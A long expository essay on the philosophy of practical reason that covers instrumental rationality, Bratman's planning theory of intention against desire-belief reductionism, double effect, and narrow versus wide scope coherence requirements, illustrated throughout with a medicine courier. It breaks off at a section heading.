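# Means-End Reasoning and Belief: How Planning Agents Form Intentions, Judge Their Means and Justify What They Do

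## What is means-end reasoning, and what goes into it?

In means-end reasoning, an agent starts with an end and works out what they have to do to achieve it. Someone who decides to give up smoking and therefore stops buying cigarettes has reasoned in this way. Philosophers call doing this well instrumental rationality. Jonathan Way's encyclopedia entry *Instrumental Rationality*, the source of the smoking example, defines it as taking necessary and effective means to one's ends. The ends can be anything, so a burglar who watches a house for a week before breaking in is instrumentally rational, though this doesn't justify the burglary.

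Philosophers have discussed means-end reasoning since at least Aristotle, who held that people deliberate about means. David Hume later wrote that reason is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions. Some philosophers who follow Hume have concluded that acting rationally consists only of fitting means to ends. If they are right, someone whose ends are not served by morality makes no mistake of reason in ignoring it.

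An agent that reasons from ends to means needs an end it is settled on, beliefs about what its possible actions would bring about, and a way of forming those beliefs. Michael Bratman, a philosopher at Stanford, wrote about being settled on an end in a series of papers in the early 1980s and then in the book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). Franz Huber of the University of Toronto has published papers and two books on beliefs about what would happen if things were otherwise. The books are *Belief and Counterfactuals* (2021) and a sequel, which the University of Toronto's *New Faculty Book Publications* announced in January 2026. Oliver Schulte, then at the University of Alberta and later at Simon Fraser University, studied ways of forming beliefs and set out his approach around the turn of the century in *Means-Ends Epistemology* (2001). Reading their theories as accounts of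 different parts of one agent is an interpretation. The three did not write as a school, and none of them has endorsed what follows from combining their theories.

Suppose a courier intends to get a box of medicine to a clinic on an island by noon. The courier may be a self-driving vehicle or a woman with a van. The courier can cross by a bridge, which closes in high wind, or by a ferry, which sails at eleven.

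### Ends and means

In ordinary speech a means is often a tool, such as the courier's van. Philosophers who write about means-end reasoning usually mean actions, intentions and decisions, including those that use tools. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) distinguishes four ways an action can help bring about an end, all of which occur in the courier example. Driving over the bridge causes the medicine to arrive. Handing the box to the nurse is part of delivering it. Buying a ferry ticket fulfils a precondition of sailing. Packing the box with ice prevents the medicine from spoiling, which would make the delivery fail.

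"End" is ambiguous too. It can refer to an action, such as delivering the medicine, or to a state of affairs, such as the clinic having the medicine. The difference usually doesn't matter, but if a helicopter brings the medicine first, the clinic has it even though the courier hasn't delivered it.

An action can also be a means to an end without guaranteeing it. The paper *Ends to Means* defends the view that an action is a means to an end insofar as it makes the end more probable than the agent's worst option would. Suppose the courier has a 90% chance of arriving by noon by taking the bridge, a 70% chance by taking the ferry, and no chance by staying in the depot. Compared with staying, both routes are means, and so is borrowing a rowing boat if that gives a 2% chance. This broad definition doesn't settle which means a rational agent has to take.

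The important distinction for that question is between necessary and sufficient means. A means is necessary if the end will not come about without it, and sufficient if taking it will bring the end about. The courier has to cross the water, so crossing is necessary. On a calm day, when both routes are running, the bridge and the ferry are each sufficient and neither is necessary. If the wind closes the bridge, the ferry becomes necessary (leaving out the rowing boat), although nothing about the ferry has changed.

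An agent can decline a means that is sufficient but not necessary without being irrational. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone intends to go to Alaska, believes that flying would get him there, and refuses to fly. He need not be irrational, since he may intend to go by sea because it is cheaper. On Way's account, instrumental rationality requires an agent to take any necessary means, and therefore some sufficient means. It does not always require the best one. Flying is the quickest way from London to Paris, but a traveller with friends along a slower route may sensibly go that way to see them. Similarly, the courier may take the ferry on a calm day to deliver a second parcel to someone at the quay.

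### Desire, belief, intention and plan

The courier "intends" the delivery, which is different from believing or desiring something. A belief is a view of how things are, such as that the bridge is open or that the ferry sails at eleven. A desire inclines an agent towards something without settling whether to pursue it. An intention settles that question, so a courier who intends to deliver the medicine is committed to doing so, now or later, and does not merely find the idea attractive.

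Desires can conflict without any irrationality, but intentions are held to a stricter standard. In *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), Bratman describes wanting both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, while knowing that he cannot do both. People often have conflicting desires like these, but if he *intended* to do both despite knowing this, he would be open to criticism as irrational. Bratman's standard is that all of an agent's intentions should fit together into one plan that could be carried out in full while the agent's beliefs are true. The courier may therefore want both the speed of the bridge and the sea air of the ferry, but it cannot rationally intend to take both for the same crossing.

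Intentions also settle choices when desires and beliefs don't favour one option. If the two routes look equally good, the courier still has to take one. Bratman points out that people settle such ties in advance and then organise other things around the result. His planning theory therefore treats intentions as states of mind in their own right, typically parts of larger plans that guide later thinking and conduct.

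"Plan" also has two uses. It can refer to an abstract structure, such as a route written on paper, or to the state of an agent who has adopted one. Bratman uses it for the state of mind. The distinction is especially important for a machine courier, because its memory may hold two hundred routes to the island, and at most one of them is its plan for this morning.

His account begins with intentions for the future, such as what the courier intends to do after lunch. In everyday talk, we also apply the notion to the further purpose with which the courier is now turning left, and to the turning itself, which it does intentionally. Not everyone agrees that a mental state lies behind all of these. Philosophers inspired by Elizabeth Anscombe hold that to intend something is already to be on the way to doing it, even if one has hardly begun. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention*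 (2009) challenges this view with the case of someone who intends to walk home by the shortest route but has taken a wrong turning. He still intends to take the shortest route, but he seems not to be on the way to doing so, since that is now impossible. Those who treat intention as a mental state can easily describe this case, and most current work on action agrees with them.

### Ends of action and ends of inquiry

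Delivering medicine is a practical end because the courier wants the world to be a certain way, whereas an epistemic end concerns what one believes. Huber, in *Means–End Philosophy* (2016), includes believing truths and disbelieving falsehoods among the cognitive goals of philosophers. Schulte gives a longer list for science, mainly settling on a correct theory, getting there fast, seldom changing one's mind on the way, and avoiding error. A courier and a local historian who both want a true belief about the ferry's punctuality have the same epistemic end, though the courier probably wants it only for the sake of deliveries and the historian might want it for no further purpose.

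Epistemic ends can conflict. A courier could avoid false beliefs about the ferry by believing nothing about it, but then it would have no true beliefs about it.

Once truth is an end, rules for forming beliefs become means, and we can ask whether a rule of inference leads to truth. Huber and Schulte both take this approach, and both call the resulting norms "hypothetical imperatives", a term from Immanuel Kant. In Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, a hypothetical imperative presents an action as good for some purpose, while a categorical imperative presents it as necessary without reference to any purpose. "Board the ferry by eleven" binds the courier only given its end, but on Kant's view, if the courier has a rational will, "Do not make promises you have no intention of keeping" binds it whatever its ends.

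A hypothetical imperative, in Kant's sense, applies to someone who wills an end. "If you want pastrami, try the corner deli" is not one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, because it depends on a mere want. Willing an end involves choosing it or committing oneself to it, which makes it closer to Bratman's intention than to desire. A person isn't irrational for failing to pursue everything he would like. Kant's principle, which Richard Lee's *Kant on the Hypothetical Imperative* spells out in logical form, is that whoever wills an end also wills the means, provided that reason has decisive influence on him, the means are indispensable, and they are in his power.

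Huber's own example is the norm that one ought to have consistent beliefs, given the goal of holding only true ones. If the courier believes that the bridge is open, that it closes whenever the wind passes fifty miles an hour, and that the wind is now at sixty, at least one of those beliefs must be false. Consistency is therefore a necessary means to the goal, and Huber justifies the norm entirely by proving this, without appealing to its seeming right. Consistency is not a sufficient means, since consistent beliefs can all be false. Someone may object that he does not care about holding only true beliefs. Huber replies that this is beside the point, because the objector is treating a hypothetical imperative as though it were categorical. In *Belief and Counterfactuals* he goes further and argues that there are no categorical imperatives. He also counts desires for knowledge or truth among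 the ends that can ground a norm, so he appears to use Kant's term more loosely than Kant did.

### Having a reason and being coherent

Suppose the courier intends to deliver by noon and believes that the ferry is the only way left, but does not intend to take the ferry. The fault is in the combination of these attitudes, so we can see it without knowing whether the clinic needs the medicine, whether the bridge really is shut, or whether the box contains medicine at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives an everyday example in which you intend to shop for groceries today and believe that you must get on your bike now to do it, but do not intend to get on your bike. Philosophers use the term structural rationality for having attitudes that fit together, and contrast it with responding correctly to one's reasons. A reason to do something is a consideration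 that counts in favour of doing it.

Someone who is mistaken about the facts can have attitudes that fit together and still have no reason to do what he intends. Suppose a man intends to drink a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him holds gin, but it holds petrol. If he intends to mix the liquid with tonic, his attitudes fit together very well, but on any view that ties reasons to how things actually are, he has no reason to mix it.

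What someone ought to do can also differ from what coherence requires because of the end itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war and who knows that intending to press a certain button is necessary and sufficient for doing so. Philosophers who derive reasons from desires seem committed to saying that he ought to intend to press it, while those who derive reasons from what is valuable will deny this. Both groups can agree that he would be incoherent if he intended to start the war but did not intend to press the button. In a more ordinary example from Way, a student intends to pass a class and believes that cheating in the exam is the only way to pass. The student ought not to cheat, which is a problem for the natural thought that whoever intends an end ought to take the means.

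Philosophers disagree about how sharply to separate coherence from responsiveness to reasons. Some use "rationality" only for coherence. Others argue that what makes attitudes incoherent is that at least one of them is guaranteed to go against the person's reasons. But even they must state the two ideas separately to connect them.

### Three questions about the courier

Bratman asks whether the courier's intentions for the day, including the noon delivery and the route, fit with one another and with its beliefs. An observer who knew the courier's mind but nothing about the weather could answer this.

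*What should the courier believe about what each route would lead to?* The courier can take only one route on a given trip. If it takes the bridge and arrives at twenty to twelve, it may think that it would have been late had it taken the ferry, but it can't observe that crossing. Philosophers call a claim about what would have happened a counterfactual. Huber's *What Should I Believe About What Would Have Been the Case?* (2014) opens with the claim that he would have been tired at noon if he had not had coffee that morning, and asks how anyone could test it, given that he did have the coffee. A counterfactual is a claim about the world, whereas a conditional belief is what an agent believes on the supposition that something is so, for instance that the bridge has closed. Huber represents conditional beliefs by ranking functions, which assign whole-number grades of disbelief to propositions,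 and uses these functions to say how conditional beliefs and counterfactuals should be related.

*Is the courier's way of forming such beliefs a good means to the truth?* This question is about a rule that the courier applies over many mornings. Suppose the courier hears about every sailing, assumes that the ferry will always sail on time, and gives up that assumption the first time the ferry fails to. The courier is then right from the start if the ferry never fails, and right from the first failure onward if it does. Schulte calls a method reliable when it is guaranteed to settle on the right answer in this way, whichever answer is right. The ferry rule is modelled on his example of a physicist who assumes that a particle does not exist until an experiment detects it. The guarantee does not include certainty. Even if the ferry never fails, the courier can never be sure that it won't fail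 later. A courier that always believes the ferry will fail some day, however often the ferry sails on time, does not have a reliable rule, because the courier stays wrong forever if the ferry never fails.

A courier can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. One reads yesterday's notice that the bridge is open, drives there and finds the barrier down. Its intentions fitted together, but its belief was false. Another tosses a coin to decide whether to believe that the ferry is running, and happens to be right. A third has tracked the ferry for years using a reliable rule, but today the ferry has broken down for the first time, so the courier's belief that it is running is false. A fourth knows that the bridge is shut, that the ferry is about to sail and that there is no other way across. At five to eleven it is still in the car park by the quay. It fully intends to be at the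 clinic by noon, but it does not intend to board the ferry.

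## Why does an agent need intentions as well as beliefs and desires?

The courier still sitting in the car park wants to be at the clinic by noon and believes that the ferry is the only way to get there. Several philosophers of action in the 1960s and 1970s held that an intention, such as the courier's intention to deliver the medicine, is just some combination of desires and beliefs like these. Bratman calls this view the desire-belief model, and he developed his planning theory as an alternative to it.

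### Intention as desire plus belief

Donald Davidson gave the model its best-known form in 1963. Suppose a driver raises her arm to signal a turn. She has what Davidson calls a "pro-attitude" towards signalling (she wants or otherwise favours it), and she believes that raising her arm is a way of signalling. This pair of attitudes is her reason for raising her arm, and it also causes the movement. Davidson needed the causal claim because a driver could have this reason and yet raise her arm only to stretch (Tolvanen 2019, *Intentions in tension*). If Davidson was right, when we say that she acted with the intention of signalling, we are only identifying the desire and belief that caused her to act, not a third state of mind.

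This works for actions already under way, but people also intend things they haven't begun. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who intends to write a book review but hasn't opened the book. Davidson came to see such cases as a problem, and in 1978 he proposed that an intention is an unconditional judgement that an action is desirable. Bratman objected that this account fails when options are tied. If the judgement is that the ferry is better than the bridge, a courier that finds them equally good can't intend to take either. If the judgement is only that the ferry is no worse, the courier can judge the same of the bridge, so it could intend to take both on one crossing.

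Others had meanwhile extended the reduction to intentions about the future. Robert Audi proposed in 1973 that someone intends to do something if he believes that he will or probably will do it, wants to do it, and has no conflicting want at least as strong. (He made exceptions for wants the person has forgotten.) Wayne Davis replied with the case of John, who is pushed out of a helicopter over a trout pond. John both expects and wants to scare the fish when he lands, because his arch-enemy is fishing there, but he hardly intends to scare them. Davis concluded that the desire and the belief must be connected. The person must believe that he will do the thing because he wants to, and must believe that this want will move him to act.

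### Wanting something most and being settled on it

Bratman began his case against the reduction in "Intention and Means-End Reasoning" (1981), and his 1987 book develops it more fully with the example of a trip to a library called Tanner. Suppose he wants above all to go to Tanner at noon. He may still be wondering whether to take the afternoon off and go to a concert, in which case he has no particular need to look up the buses to Tanner. If he *intends* to go, he will normally stop weighing up the concert, look up the buses, choose one, and set off when the time comes. Bratman concludes that an intention has three features that even the strongest desire can lack. It controls what the agent does rather than merely influencing it, it resists reconsideration, and the agent reasons from it to further intentions about means. The third feature depends on the second, since there is little point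 in working out how to get somewhere while still deciding whether to go.

One option is to add a belief, as Audi did. Gilbert Harman argued that intending to do something involves believing that one will do it, partly because this explains how people can reason from their intentions. They treat what they are going to do as a fact and plan around it. Bratman doubts that people always have this belief. He might intend to stop at a bookshop on the way home while knowing that he tends to go into "automatic pilot" once he is on his bicycle. He then believes neither that he will stop nor that he will forget, but he still plans to stop. One aim of the 1981 paper was to explain how people reason from their intentions without assuming that they believe they will carry them out.

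An agent can also have the desire and the belief without the intention. In an example from Alfred Mele, which Tolvanen discusses, Alan wants to humiliate Carl at a party more than he wants anything incompatible with doing so. He thinks it would be wrong and decides not to. But he has resisted such desires only a quarter of the time, so he expects to give in. Alan meets Audi's conditions for intending to humiliate Carl, although he has decided against it. Tolvanen sketches a possible reductionist reply to such cases, which is that someone who says "I intend to quit drinking" is deceiving himself unless quitting is what he wants most. This is hard to accept, because it implies that when people give in to a stronger desire, they no longer have the intention they are breaking.

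Neil Sinhababu's *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* (2013) is the most developed reply to Bratman, and it requires more for intention than a strong desire. Someone intends an outcome if he desires it, he believes that a situation will arise in which some behaviour of his would make it more likely, and this desire and belief would make him begin the behaviour *without further practical reasoning* once he believed the situation had arrived. The man who is still thinking about the concert fails the last condition if he would have to finish deliberating before setting off, so he doesn't yet intend to go to Tanner, however much he wants to.

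Sinhababu explains reasoning about means by the power of desires to direct attention. Someone may already have all the beliefs he needs to work out how to enter his house without a key, but he works it out only when he is locked out and wants to get in. Similarly, a desire to go to Tanner makes a person notice the bus. This explanation is plausible but seems too broad, because desires draw attention to ways of satisfying them whether or not the agent has settled on anything. On this account, a courier that likes both routes should keep noticing ways to use the bridge after it has chosen the ferry.

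The difficulty is greatest when the desires are equally strong. Bratman imagines driving to San Francisco with equally good reasons for taking route 101 and route 280. He picks 101, which means turning right at Page Mill Road. His reasons are still equal when he gets to the junction, but he doesn't compare the routes again, and it would be irrational for him to carry on towards 280 while still intending to take 101. On Sinhababu's account, when desires are nearly equal, small fluctuations can tip an agent one way and then the other, as when Tanya switches several times between vodka and tequila while walking to the bar. People do dither like this, but they also pick one of two equal routes and stick to it, and a reductionist has to explain that with some extra desire, such as a desire to be done with choosing.

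### Why limited agents make plans

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman asks why we form intentions about the future instead of deciding everything at the last moment. He gives two reasons. Deliberation takes time and other resources, so an agent that left every decision until the moment of action would often decide badly or too late. Agents also need to coordinate what they do now with what they will do later, and with what other people do.

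Settling choices early can save an agent a lot of deliberation. Suppose the courier has six choices to make this morning, with four options each, which gives 4⁶, or 4,096, ways to spend it. If the courier settles the choices one at a time, it considers at most 24 options, and fewer if its earlier decisions rule some out. It may miss the best of the 4,096, but it will leave the depot in time. Deciding early also helps the nurse, who has to leave her ward at twenty to twelve to meet the courier and needs to know whether to walk to the quay or the bridge.

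The plans that do this are partial. At eight the courier may have decided to deliver the medicine by noon and to take the ferry, but not when to set off or which road to take to the quay. Its plan is also hierarchical. Buying the ticket and taking the road to the quay are parts of a plan for crossing, which is itself part of the plan for the delivery. If the ferry company cancels the sailing, the courier can replace the plan for crossing and keep the rest. Some details never need to enter the plan. Bratman describes a skilled basketball player who has to stop on his left foot to take a jump shot. The player knows this, but he only needs to intend to take the shot, because he plans at a level of detail that suits his skills.

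A partial plan has gaps, and the agent has to fill them in time. If the courier intends to take the eleven o'clock ferry, the courier must work out how to be on board by eleven, and this makes some options relevant that would otherwise not be worth considering. The underlying requirement is means-end coherence, which is roughly that an agent must settle on means by the time it believes it needs them.

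A rational agent's plans have to fit together, so existing plans also rule options out. Bratman calls this role of plans a "filter of admissibility". In his example, he is due to fly home on Sunday evening and has to get from his hotel to the airport. He could take an afternoon limousine, but he is planning to meet an old friend then, so the limousine is inadmissible. A taxi or a bus after the meeting would be admissible. He uses his desires and beliefs to choose between only these admissible options, weighing speed and convenience against cost.

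Suppose the courier is choosing how to get to the quay. It could take the motorway, which is quick but has a toll, or the coast road, which is slow but free. It could also go via a garage with a sale on tyres, but then it would reach the quay at half past eleven. Its plan to catch the ferry rules out the garage, however cheap the tyres are, so it doesn't have to work out how large a discount would make up for a late delivery.

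None of this would save much effort if the courier kept reconsidering the ferry. Suppose it hears at ten that the bridge has dropped its toll for the day. By then it has bought a ticket and told the nurse to come to the quay, so changing routes would mean undoing these arrangements as well as comparing the routes again, which itself takes time. Bratman therefore thinks that agents should keep to their plans by default, and that habit, rather than further deliberation, mostly determines when they reconsider. An agent can still drop a plan, and when it ought to do so is a separate question. If nothing has led the courier to reconsider by eleven, its intention normally leads it to board.

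The argument from limited resources explains well why agents like us need to settle things in advance, but it is weaker as an argument against the desire-belief model. In the abstract of a talk, Tenenbaum, a philosopher at Toronto, observes that the argument's primary target isn't belief-desire psychology. The argument concerns which principles an agent with limited resources should follow, and such an agent could in principle store its plans as suitably arranged desires and beliefs.

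A reductionist still has to explain why plans are stable and why they exclude conflicting options. Michael Ridge, another reductionist, adds to the account of intention a desire not to deliberate further unless something new comes up. Sinhababu objects that such a desire would make people watch their own minds for signs of deliberation, whereas they usually just stop. He thinks that stability hardly needs explaining, since people don't constantly reconsider their beliefs either, but that we do need to explain why people sometimes reconsider an intention without learning anything new. In his example, Susie intends to leave Robert and knows exactly how he will plead with her, but changes her mind when she sees him do it, because the sight strengthens her desire to stay. On this view, an intention is stable when the desires that make it up are stable. Bratman can accept the example, because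 he claims only that intentions normally resist reconsideration, but Sinhababu can readily explain why some intentions resist it better than others.

Sinhababu explains exclusion by beliefs about the future. If someone believes he will be at Tanner at noon, he won't plan to be elsewhere at noon, just as someone who believes he won't be Pope at noon can't intend to issue a papal bull then. This probably explains a good deal of actual planning. It doesn't cover the absent-minded cyclist, who plans to stop at the bookshop but has no belief that he will. He would still be making a mistake if he also planned to ride straight home without stopping. Sinhababu also says he isn't giving an account of what makes action rational. His theory can predict that people will seldom have conflicting plans, but it leaves open what is wrong with having them, which is half of what Bratman wanted to explain.

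### Trying for two things at once

If intentions are parts of plans, how are they related to doing something intentionally? Bratman argues against the obvious answer, which he calls the Simple View: whoever does something intentionally intends to do it. His argument uses a video game example and has three stages.

In the first stage, a player guides a missile towards a target. He is skilled, but the game is hard and he doubts he will succeed. He hits the target in the way he was trying to, so he hits it intentionally. The Simple View implies that he intended to hit it, which seems acceptable. In the second stage, he is ambidextrous and plays two such games at once, one with each hand. He hits target 1 and misses target 2. Again he hits target 1 intentionally, so the Simple View implies that he intended to hit it and, since he was trying equally hard to hit target 2, that he intended to hit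 that too.

In the third stage, he knows the games are linked so that the machines shut down if he is about to hit both targets. He can hit either target but not both, and there is a reward for hitting either. He plays both games anyway, which can be a good strategy. Suppose he has a 30% chance of hitting each target, the outcomes are independent, and the machines shut down whenever both shots would have succeeded. His chance of the reward is then 42% if he plays both games (2 × 0.3 × 0.7) and 30% if he plays one. With the other assumptions unchanged, playing both is better whenever his chance on each game is below one half. Bratman then supposes that he hits target 1 and argues as follows.

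1. The player hits target 1 intentionally.
2. If the Simple View is true, he intends to hit target 1.
3. His attitude to target 2 is the same, so he intends to hit target 2 as well.
4. He knows that he can't hit both, so it would be irrational of him to have both intentions.
5. He isn't being irrational.

The Simple View must therefore be false. By symmetry, he intends to hit neither target 1 nor target 2. He may intend only to *try* to hit each.

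One objection to the fourth step is that only intentions about the future have to be consistent. Bratman answers that the player may have planned the games that morning as part of his day, and that nobody thinks beliefs about the present may be less consistent than beliefs about the future. The reward doesn't excuse inconsistent intentions either, because the player can pursue it just as well by intending to try for each target. A defender of the Simple View could instead reject the first step and claim that the player intentionally hits *one of the two* targets, but not target 1 in particular. That would be right if he had aimed a single shot at the pair, but he steers towards target 1 by watching it, and he stops because he sees that he has hit it.

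Bratman replaces the Simple View with a looser connection between intention and intentional action. Someone who acts intentionally intends something, but not necessarily the thing he does intentionally. Hitting target 1 is in what Bratman calls the "motivational potential" of the player's intention, which means the player could hit it intentionally while carrying out that intention. Bratman concedes that the term is a placeholder for a fuller theory, and he offers part of one. Roughly, the player hits the target intentionally if he wants to hit it, intends to try for that reason, and hits it through his skill in the way he was trying to.

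Hugh McCann objected that this multiplies states that resemble intentions, since the player now has both an intention to try and a desire that guides his aim at the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a simpler alternative, in which the player does intend to hit each target, but good reasons can outweigh the demand for consistency. Reductionists can go further and deny that the two intentions conflict. Sinhababu thinks that a basketball player who throws from beyond halfway as time runs out intends the ball to go in, although he knows it probably won't, and that his teammates would be upset if he denied intending it. By the same standard, the video-game player intends to hit target 1 and intends to hit target 2. Since he doesn't believe that he will hit either, his beliefs don't conflict, and neither intention excludes the other.

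This blurs a distinction that a planner needs, though it fits the way people talk about long shots. Suppose the courier applies for a place on the ferry and a place on a cargo plane, through a booking system that cancels both applications if both are about to succeed. Each application is unlikely to succeed, so it makes sense to try for both. But the courier shouldn't yet tell the nurse to meet it at the quay or at the airfield. It could start making such arrangements if it had settled on the ferry. Trying for something is different from building a plan on it, whether or not we use the word "intend" for long shots, and Bratman's use of the word marks that difference.

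### Intended means and foreseen side effects

An agent can also bring something about knowingly without having planned it. Bratman intends to run a marathon and knows that this will wear down his shoes. If the shoes are a family heirloom and he notices the damage as he runs, we might well say that he wears them down intentionally. But he doesn't *intend* to wear them down, and he has no interest in finding ways to do so.

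The 1987 book examines this distinction with a harder case, which Di Nucci quotes at length in *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*. Two pilots want to help win a war by weakening the enemy. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school, killing the children to terrorise the population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant. He knows that the children in the school next to it will die, and after much worry has concluded that destroying the plant is worth it. Bratman says that Terror Bomber intends to kill the children, while Strategic Bomber only expects to. He supports this with three tests drawn from the roles that intentions play in planning.

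*Does the agent reason about how to bring the effect about?* Terror Bomber has to work out what time of day to attack and which bombs to use in order to kill the children. Strategic Bomber has to work out how to destroy the plant, but not how to kill the children.

*Does the effect constrain the agent's other intentions?* Suppose each pilot considers a troop movement that would cause the enemy to evacuate the school. Terror Bomber has to reject it because it conflicts with his plan, but Strategic Bomber has no such reason.

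*Does the effect guide the agent's efforts?* If both bombers learn in mid-air that the children have moved to another school, Terror Bomber will try to follow them, while Strategic Bomber will carry on to the plant.

The same tests apply to the courier. Suppose it takes the last vehicle space on the ferry, knowing that this will leave a tourist behind on the quay. Leaving her behind is a side effect, because the courier doesn't look for ways to do it, has no objection to a plan that would make room for her, and won't try to leave someone else behind if a bigger ferry turns up.

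Bratman accepts that Strategic Bomber kills the children intentionally, because we use "intentionally" partly to pick out what people can be responsible for, and people are responsible for harm they foresee. He therefore doesn't offer the distinction as an excuse. According to the principle of double effect, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a side effect that would be wrong to cause as a means. In a passage reprinted in The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*, Bratman says he is mainly interested in the psychology behind this principle, not in the principle itself.

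Strategic Bomber weighed the deaths and decided to go ahead, so he seems to have decided on the whole package of destroying the plant and killing the children. If people intend whatever they decide on, he intends the deaths after all. Rozeboom's *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation* (2015) explains that Harman avoided this conclusion by denying that people decide on whole packages, whereas Bratman denied that they intend everything they decide on. Bratman's answer fits the tests, because Strategic Bomber can accept the whole package and still make further plans only about the plant.

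Reductionists have a good answer to the standard version of the case. Sinhababu holds that an agent desires, and so intends, each event in the chain that leads from his behaviour to his goal. The children's deaths are a link in the chain that Terror Bomber has in mind, but not in the one that Strategic Bomber has in mind. This difference in desire also explains the test results, because only Terror Bomber sees the deaths as a means to his goal.

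The answer works less well if the pilots agree about what would help. Di Nucci supposes that both believe that killing the children and destroying the munitions would each weaken the enemy, and that both want equally to win. He asks why their intentions would then differ. He is concerned with morality, and he points out that Terror Bomber has a duty to choose the munitions, which would explain why we judge him more harshly without appealing to double effect. If Strategic Bomber is horrified by the deaths, a reductionist can say that this horror outweighs any desire for them as a means. But suppose that he is callous, regards the two targets as equally useful, and picked the plant by tossing a coin. On the way he learns that the children have moved to another school. He flies on to the plant, although his desires and beliefs favour following the children just as much. As at Page Mill Road,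 the reductionist needs to find something in the pilot's desires that keeps him on course, while Bratman can say that the pilot has already settled on the plant.

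## What exactly does means-end coherence require?

The courier sits in the car park with no intention of boarding the ferry, its only way across. On Bratman's planning theory, this makes it means-end incoherent. His paper "Intention, Belief, and Instrumental Rationality" (2009) states the requirement more exactly. If an agent intends an end E, believes that a means M is necessary for E, and believes that M will happen only if it intends M, then it must intend M. For the courier, E is being at the clinic by noon and M is boarding the ferry.

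The requirement has to include the belief that M will happen only if the agent intends it. Otherwise, agents would have to intend foreseen side effects, such as the tourist being left behind on the quay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a dentist who intends to remove a tooth and believes that she can't do so without causing pain. She has to intend to use her instruments, since she won't use them otherwise, but she doesn't have to intend the pain, because she expects it to come whether she intends it or not.

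Timing also matters, because an agent that lacks the intention is incoherent only if it believes that it needs to intend the means *now*. A new doctoral student may believe that she will get her degree only if she one day intends to submit the final paperwork. She isn't incoherent if she has no such intention yet, because she can trust herself to form it when the thesis is finished. Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law and practical reason, concluded that people may seldom have the opportunity to be incoherent in this way. The courier has that opportunity if it can see that the crew is about to raise the ramp.

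Even then, an agent with limited powers needs a moment to adjust. If the courier learned only a second ago that the bridge is shut, we wouldn't call it irrational for not yet intending to board. Some philosophers therefore require an agent with the relevant attitudes at one time to have the new intention at a later time. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the permissible delay seems to vary with the circumstances and the agent's abilities, so it is hard to state in a general rule. It is simpler to define incoherence at a single moment and excuse an agent that is still adjusting.

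The rowing boat raises a different difficulty. The courier may believe it will arrive by noon only if it takes the ferry, and still give the boat a 2% chance. Nuñez argued in 2020 that an agent in this position can rationally intend the end without intending the means. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, you believe you will be on time only if you steal your neighbour's car, which you won't do, but there is a very small chance you could make it by bicycle. The encyclopedia suggests that being on time is then your goal rather than something you intend. This seems right for the courier. If it rows, it hopes rather than intends to arrive by noon, and it shouldn't make arrangements with the nurse that depend on arriving by then.

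### Narrow and wide scope

"It must intend M" can mean two things. On the narrow-scope reading, an agent with the intention and the beliefs is required to form one particular attitude, the intention to take the means. On the wide-scope reading, the agent is required only to avoid the whole combination. The notation in Schroeder's *Instrumental Mythology* makes the difference easy to see, and we can adapt it by letting R stand for "rationality requires that":

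- Narrow: if you intend E and believe that E requires you to intend M, then R(you intend M).
- Wide: R(if you intend E and believe that E requires you to intend M, then you intend M).

The courier can stop being incoherent in four ways, which the two readings classify differently.

| What the courier does | Narrow scope | Wide scope |
|---|---|---|
| Forms the intention to board | Complies | Complies |
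| Gives up arriving by noon | Requirement lapses | Complies |
| Stops believing that the ferry is necessary | Requirement lapses | Complies |
| Stops believing that it will board only if it intends to | Requirement lapses | Complies |

The main argument for wide scope concerns bad ends. Suppose a ruler intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. Given the narrow requirement, we can infer by modus ponens that rationality requires him to intend to kill his rival. The wide requirement doesn't license this inference, because deriving "R(q)" from "R(if p, then q)" and "p" takes an extra rule, factual detachment, which most philosophers who work on this reject. The ruler still has to change something, but he can do so by giving up his intention to stay in power.

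The same problem arises for beliefs. If someone believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly, those beliefs don't make it reasonable for him to believe that he can fly. John Broome, a philosopher at Oxford, pointed out that if beliefs did make it reasonable to believe what they entail, any belief could make itself reasonable, since every proposition entails itself.

Defenders of narrow scope can accept the conclusion about the ruler and deny that it is alarming. On their view, the ruler can be rationally required to intend the murder without having any reason to intend it. The argument from bad ends is much stronger if coherence ever brings reasons with it, but whether it does is a further question. Another response is to restrict the principle to ends that the agent ought to have. Rippon, in *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle*, objects that the restricted principle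 cannot explain what is rational about good means-end reasoning towards bad ends, as when the burglar watches the house for a week.

The main argument against wide scope is that it treats all ways of resolving the incoherence as equally good. Suppose the courier can't face the crossing and, for that reason alone, comes to believe there must be another ferry at half past eleven. It no longer has the forbidden combination of attitudes, so it satisfies the wide requirement, but it has hardly become more rational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping*, giving up the belief about means seems less rational than giving up the end or intending the means, and giving up the end can seem more like escaping the requirement than complying with it. Niko Kolodny, a defender of narrow scope, holds that a requirement should reflect which attitudes an agent may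 base on which others. An agent can reason from its end to an intention to take the means, but not from its reluctance to take the means to a new belief about ferry times.

Defenders of wide scope reply that a separate norm prohibits basing beliefs on reluctance. I think this reply succeeds, because inventing a ferry would be a mistake even if the courier did intend to board the one at eleven. The narrow reading also fails to explain why inventing a ferry is worse than giving up on noon, since its requirement lapses in both cases.

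Another objection to wide scope comes from ordinary language. Most philosophers of language don't take "must" to govern the whole conditional in sentences like "If you intend to be there by noon, you must board". But advocates of wide scope don't have to claim that it does. They can state their requirement without "if", as a prohibition on intending the end and having the relevant beliefs while not intending the means. Bratman accepts wide scope, and the prohibition fits his idea that the fault lies in how attitudes combine.

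### Is it really a requirement on belief?

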